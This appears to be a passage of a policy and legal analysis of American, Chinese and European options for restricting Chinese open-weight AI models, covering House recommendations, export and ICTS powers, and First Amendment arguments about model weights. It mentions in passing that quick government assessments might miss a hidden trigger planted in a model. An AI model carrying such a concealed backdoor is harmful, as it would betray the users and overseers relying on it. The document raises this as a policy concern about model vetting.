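The two House committees that studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere began their work in April 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published twelve recommendations on 20 November, shortly after President Trump returned from meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

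Several of the recommendations are meant to produce an American alternative. The chairmen want the government to open national computing facilities to companies that develop open-weight models, and want agencies to buy American models. Other recommendations concern the models companies already use. Smalley reports that the committees call for a standard way to show where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help an organisation that bans Chinese models but may have bought one inside another company's tool. The committees also want systematic evaluations of Chinese models, and would bar them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

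That last recommendation could affect sensitive technical work the most. The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure, so the rule might stop an American hospital from using GLM-5.3 to analyse malware, depending on how Congress defined a sensitive function. The hospital could use an American model such as Ergo instead, but there are no public tests of Ergo's security work comparable to those of GLM-5.3.

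The chairmen's best argument is a comparison with telecommunications. In the foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, they recall that a congressional committee warned in 2012 about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The government could have avoided much of that expense by acting early. The chairmen think a model is even harder to remove because it is harder to trace than equipment.

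DoorDash's own estimates partly contradict this, since the company expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Switching models also does not require work on radio masts. The comparison works better for hidden use, where nobody knows which models need replacing, and the bill of materials addresses that problem without a ban.

Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reports that the House committee on China recommended excluding Chinese models from federal agencies' and contractors' work in April 2025, before the investigation began. Two months later, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk describes it as a ban on federal agencies buying or using AI from companies with ties to foreign adversaries unless they first get approval.

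Other bills would target the developers. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). A milder bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

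| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a private American company that runs Chinese weights itself |
|---|---|---|
| State and agency bans on DeepSeek | In force | None, unless it works on the government's devices or networks |
| Removal of DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | In force | None outside defence work |
| Distillation advisory | Published, not binding | None directly |
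| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | Agencies might reject products that contain the model |
| Sanctions for improper copying (Huizenga) | Proposed | Indirect, if the government sanctions the developer |
| Exclusion from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by the House chairmen | It would have to use another model for that work |
| Mandatory disclosure of Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration | It would have to find out and declare what it uses |
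| Sanctions or trade bans on open-weight developers | Reportedly considered, then put aside | Unclear without a text |

No U.S. federal measure appears to prohibit ordinary American businesses from downloading and running Chinese open-weight models.

### Building an alternative

Some opponents of a ban still want the government to reduce the use of Chinese models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that if the United States gave up on open weights, Chinese models would spread through the rest of the world, where American safety research would have less influence on them. Hedlin also thinks the American and Chinese governments could agree on safety standards more easily if both countries had strong open-weight models, since each government would be accepting limits on its own developers.

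Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would set standards for performance and safety and promise to pay any American developer whose open-weight model met them. He estimates that this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The case for paying is that free weights bring in little revenue, so private investors underfund them. But large payments might still favour companies like Amazon, which could afford to publish a model anyway, and developers might tune their models to the government's tests. Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to train on their outputs, which would make distillation legal for those companies and bring the closed developers some revenue.

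In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that CISA issue alerts about these systems. It also called for best practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Such assessments could help someone choosing a model for a hospital, but three days is very little time to produce one. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost five weeks after Zhipu unveiled the model. A quick report could cover standard tests of ability and refusals, but would probably miss a hidden trigger.

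On 24 September 2026, Hedlin noted a prediction that governments will ban open-weight models "before too long". The United States has not banned them in the ten weeks since, but that is little evidence against the prediction because it had no deadline.

### Whether China will keep publishing weights

The supply of Chinese open-weight models also depends on Beijing. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it wants, and must therefore have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also demanded security and control. Some observers took the call for open source as a firm commitment, but Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

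Releasing open-weight models has benefited China. It has put Chinese technology into companies' systems around the world, and it helps startups attract investors and staff. It also helps developers that are short of chips, because other companies can host their models, as they did with Kimi K3.

Webster doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to organise. The state already checks internet users' identities and monitors the large platforms, so dissidents would struggle to reach many people without being traced. The best models also need expensive hardware, and their training includes some political discipline. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger for a crackdown, though they had evidently not persuaded Beijing to impose one by August.

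Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, made a similar forecast on 8 July. He told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China, like the United States, might come to consider models as capable as Mythos too dangerous to release, especially as open weights. Two releases in the autumn were some evidence that this would not happen quickly. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 despite its much stronger hacking skills, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

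Moonshot says it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing it. There is no public evidence that the government asked for this, but the change suggests how Chinese developers could keep publishing weights while lowering the risk. If other developers did the same, the clinic in Frankfurt would lose nothing, but a security team would need to keep older models or rely on closed ones and their filters.

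The House chairmen interpret China's openness as a plan to create dependence. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with strong ties to Chinese technology. They also say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The documents show that officials want influence, but the chip shortages and search for investors that Webster describes would give companies reason to publish weights even without such a plan, and both explanations can be true.

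The Chinese government has less power over foreign users of a model with published weights than it would over users of a hosted service. It could withhold the next version, and developers could make their licences stricter, but it cannot switch off copies held abroad. So far the United States has used the stronger control that hosting allows, by cutting off the rest of the world from Fable.

A user who kept Kimi K3.1 Pro after Chinese releases stopped would instead fall behind gradually. After a year, the lag Raschka measured would have grown from about three months to about fifteen. By then the user would probably have switched to an American or European open-weight model.

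### Europe and other countries

The EU has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Its AI Act exempts developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing certain technical documents, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require large users to get a separate agreement, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for this exemption.

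The exemption also does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. With the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, K3 would cross that line at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

or about 16 trillion. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the smaller K2, so K3 is probably above the line. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, whether they publish the weights or not.

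The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order could stop European hosts from offering K3, but it would be hard to apply to copies people had already downloaded. The duties fall on the developer rather than on a clinic that merely uses the model.

Most other countries have no leading developer of their own to regulate. Hedlin cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and France and Britain one each. The analyst Bresnick told Fortune (2026) that unpredictable American regulation helps China present itself as the responsible provider of a public good, but he considered price and the freedom to adapt Chinese models bigger reasons for their use.

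*Fable's Return and Fallout* observes that the June order gives foreign governments a reason to want an alternative to American services. Few of them could build one quickly. A hospital outside the United States and China can protect itself more cheaply by keeping a tested open-weight model on its own hardware and using a closed model for work that could wait nineteen days. If it prefers a European developer, it can choose Mistral Large 4, though it would probably give up some capability.

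## Legal arguments about restricting published weights

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware no longer depends on the developer, but a government could still make it unlawful to buy, host or use the model. In the United States, officials' power to do this depends on export rules, emergency and procurement powers, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. No court appears to have ruled on a restriction on published weights, so lawyers have to argue from cases about encryption, 3D-printable guns and TikTok.

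### The exclusion for published material

The Commerce Department's export rules do not cover unclassified technology and software that has been published. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines material as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as through posting on an open website. An American who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can therefore generally send the file to a colleague abroad without an export licence, although sanctions on the recipient could still forbid it.

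Kimi K3 probably qualifies for the exclusion because its licence lets anyone redistribute the weights, although it limits some commercial use. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, and Notebookcheck reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. Weights that a developer gives only to approved applicants probably would not qualify.

The department wrote the exclusion and can narrow it, as it has already done twice. The rules still cover some published encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even if those files are on the internet. The department could add an exception for the weights of very capable models, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can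 still work only at the right chokepoints. A government therefore has to act before release or control something other than the weights, such as a hosting service or a contract.

Export rules are also a poor tool for keeping Chinese models out of the United States, because an American who downloads one is importing it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls applying export controls to imports "puzzling".

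### Where a government could intervene

A government has the most control over a developer that has not yet published its weights, because nobody else has a copy. The Commerce Department can send an American company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export now requires a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the June 2026 order against Anthropic as such a letter. To stop a developer from publishing weights, the department might also have to amend the exclusion for published material, because posting a file openly counts as publishing it.

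Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's claim of power over a model as novel. But a developer who challenged that claim could lose in court. Cremean (2026) finds that courts defer to the export agencies, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual review of agency action, though developers can still bring constitutional claims.

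Users could get round such a control by choosing a model from another country. If the department allowed publication only to approved recipients, the developer would have to check everyone's identity. That would destroy "the core of open access", according to a Just Security article on software export bans. China could also restrict its own developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that China was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models.

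**Download sites** are the next possible target. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in information technology linked to a foreign adversary. The department's ICTS rules, which implement the order, cover software updates and the hosting of applications for download. The department might therefore order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models.

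*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the government could enforce a ban through download platforms and cloud hosts. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* predicts that a rushed ban would fail because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. These views are compatible if the aim is to reduce new use. Most companies would obey an order against Hugging Face, but a determined user could turn to a foreign site or someone else's copy. That would make the fingerprint check more important.

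The ICTS programme is legally vulnerable because it is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act's Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020, two federal judges relied on the provision when they blocked orders against TikTok. The next administration withdrew the orders before an appeals court ruled. No court has decided whether weights are informational materials, although a company that sued over the June order made a similar argument about Fable.

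**Cloud hosts** are easier to control because a few large companies do much of the hosting. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using ICTS to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. It cites as precedents the 2024 ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and a January 2025 rule on Chinese technology in connected cars. The car rule is a weaker precedent than it seems because it exempted open-source software whose complete source code people can read. Weights do not quite fit that exemption, but their publisher could argue that the same reasoning applies.

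A hosting ban would take the largest models away from most users, who cannot afford the hardware to run them. They could use a foreign host, but would then have to send their prompts abroad.

Sanctions on a developer might have much the same effect, because they could bar large hosts from signing or paying for the agreement they need to offer Kimi K3. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires no such agreement, so sanctions on DeepSeek would be less of an obstacle.

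Under the June order, the Commerce Department treated access to Fable as an export of the model. That theory would be harder to use against a host of published weights, because the published exclusion takes open weights outside the export rules. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The answer could then be subject to export rules even if the model were not. No court has settled either theory.

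**Government contractors** have less protection because the government can choose what it buys. After the dispute over Huawei, Congress barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if they don't use it for government work. Congress could do the same for companies that use certain models. Agencies could also start with voluntary standards and later require contractors to follow them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that federal guidance on protecting sensitive information became a condition of defence contracts in this way. A contractor could avoid such a rule by giving up federal work or, if the rule allowed it, keeping the model in a separate part of the business.

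Procurement power has limits, however. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered orders that barred agencies from using Anthropic's products and defence contractors from doing any business with the company. It called the government's supporting record "slim". The judge ruled the measures illegal in August, but a narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A ban on Chinese models would probably be supported by a stronger record, especially if Congress passed it after public tests.

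Commercial users could also come under ICTS, which defines a transaction to include the use of a technology. Large companies would mostly comply with a restriction, but a renamed model on a private server is hard to detect. *Regulate, Don't Ban* objects to using national-security powers to settle complaints about copying. It proposes sending those complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. The commission could do little about downloads, because a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect* (2015) that its power covers physical articles and not files sent over the internet.

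Banning **private possession** would probably take a new statute, and enforcing it would mean searching people's computers. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish someone for having obscene films at home, but it later allowed states to punish possession of images of child sexual abuse. Whether *Stanley* would help the owner of a model depends partly on whether weights are speech.

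### Are weights speech?

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of encryption software. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish the source code for an encryption algorithm or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won (Rozenshtein 2024, Lawfare). The district court held that the code and the paper were both speech, so the licensing requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that people need official permission before they speak.

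A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999 that source code is protected expression, largely because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected expression, but it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. *Karn* (1996) had upheld restrictions on a disk of source code that anyone could buy in a printed book. These cases support the claim that source code can be speech, but they do not rule out all government restrictions on it.

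Weights are harder to defend as speech because people cannot read them the way they read source code. Rozenshtein argues that weights work as instructions to a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech". On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

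A February 2026 decision favours Rozenshtein's side. New Jersey had banned distributing gun-printing files to people without a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a federal appeals court wrote that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The publisher lost because its complaint did not give enough facts to show which kind of code it was distributing. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the ruling a new obstacle.

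Anyone challenging a ban on weights in that court would need to show how people use weights to communicate. Safety researchers could say that they study a model's weights, alter them and publish the altered version so that others can check their findings. That argument is weaker for a company that uses a model only to answer customers. In August, the gun-file publisher asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further evidence of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026). A ruling could matter a great deal for weights.

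Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them because of what they do. In *Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. Under that reasoning, a rule aimed at a model's ability to build exploits would have a better chance of being upheld than one aimed at its answers about Taiwan.

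The user may have rights too. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the right to receive information, whatever its source. The Supreme Court applied that right in *Lamont* (1965), when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that outputs are not protected as speech because neither the developer nor the user expresses the ideas in them. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection, though weaker, to tools that help people speak. Under either argument, a total ban on use would need more justification than a rule about what agencies buy.

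The government's best precedent for a broad restriction may be the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Court relied mainly on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, which is a weak reason to restrict a model that runs on a disconnected machine. The government would have to rely on hidden flaws, dependence or misuse, and the evidence for each is different. A restriction based on the danger of Chinese propaganda would target ideas, and such restrictions are usually the hardest to defend.

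### What a licensing system would need

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because a court could strike down a system without these protections if it later decided that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, it has to go to court and prove its case, and the court has to rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot favour the applicants they like. Content-neutral permit systems need fewer protections, but they still need adequate standards and access to a court.

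For weights, this might mean publishing thresholds for dangerous abilities and giving the agency 30 days to test a model. The developer could then publish unless a judge ordered otherwise. A judge could examine dangerous test results in private. The "is informed" letter has few of these protections, since it is confidential and the company must comply before it can challenge the letter. Thirty days might, however, be too short to find a hidden trigger.

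### Other countries' control over their own AI

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

The answer to their last question depends on which weights a government restricts. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing weights, other countries would have fewer alternatives to Chinese models. If it only stopped Americans from using Chinese models, a clinic in Frankfurt would be largely unaffected, unless the ban also forced Hugging Face or American cloud companies to remove those models worldwide. The clinic would then have to download them from a European or Chinese site.

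However, free weights do not make a country fully independent. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) makes the same comparison with Huawei as the House chairmen and argues that China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and gains from the resulting dependence. A country can reduce that risk by running the models on other suppliers' hardware and testing replacements. In a July statement, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose members include the United States and China, encouraged governments to support open-source models with strong security assurance. The statement does not commit either country to keeping weights available.

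### Three scenarios for users

Suppose a university group in Boston has downloaded GLM-5.3, adapted it to classify DNA sequences and published a paper about the results. Three possible American bans on Chinese models would likely have the following effects.

| Ban | Copy already downloaded | Updates | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The group can keep it, but perhaps not use it for federal work | Still available | The paper is unaffected |
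| Commercial hosting | The group can run it on its own hardware | Harder to get if the ban covers download sites | The paper stays lawful, but fewer readers can repeat the work |
| Use | The group has to stop using it and perhaps delete it | Unlawful to use, and perhaps to download | The paper stays lawful, but Americans need an exemption to repeat the work |

The wording of a **procurement ban** would determine how much the group had to change. A rule about products sold to the government would not affect its research. A rule about work done under federal contracts would require the group to use a different model for that work, and a rule like the one on Huawei equipment could make the university choose between the model and its contracts. Universities receive much of their federal money as grants, so they would also have to check whether the ban covered those.

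A contractor would need to know which models its suppliers use. If it knowingly or recklessly certified that it used no Chinese models when its coding tool included one, it could face a claim for three times the government's loss. It would face much less risk if it had checked properly and made an honest mistake.

The Kaspersky order is a useful guide to how **a ban on commercial hosting** would affect existing users. Americans who already had the antivirus software could keep it without penalty, but from 29 September 2024 Kaspersky could no longer send them updates. Antivirus software soon becomes unreliable without updates, but a model's weights keep working as before. The group could also still update the program that runs the model, such as vLLM, because someone else supplies it.

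If the group loads GLM-5.3 onto a server rented from CoreWeave, it is unclear whether the government would regard CoreWeave as a host or merely as the owner of a computer. An order that covered rented machines would affect far more users than one that covered only ready-made model services. The group's adapted version could also disappear from American sites, since it contains Zhipu's weights. Readers without suitable hardware could then not rerun the study, although they could still examine the prompts and answers if the group had published them.

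**Under a ban on use**, owning the hardware would no longer protect users. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for use that was lawful at the time, but Congress could make continued use an offence. A careful law would set a date for stopping and specify whether owners had to delete their copies. It could also exempt security testing and checks of published results. Without such exemptions, an incident responder could not lawfully use GLM-5.3 even on a disconnected machine, and the Boston group could not lawfully repeat an experiment if a reviewer asked.

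The paper would have much stronger protection than the model, because it is plainly speech. Courts might still have to decide whether the group could publish its adapted weights as part of the scientific record. If courts followed the reasoning in *Bernstein*, the group could argue that other researchers need the weights to understand and test its findings. Under the New Jersey ruling, the group would have to support that argument with facts about how researchers use the weights.
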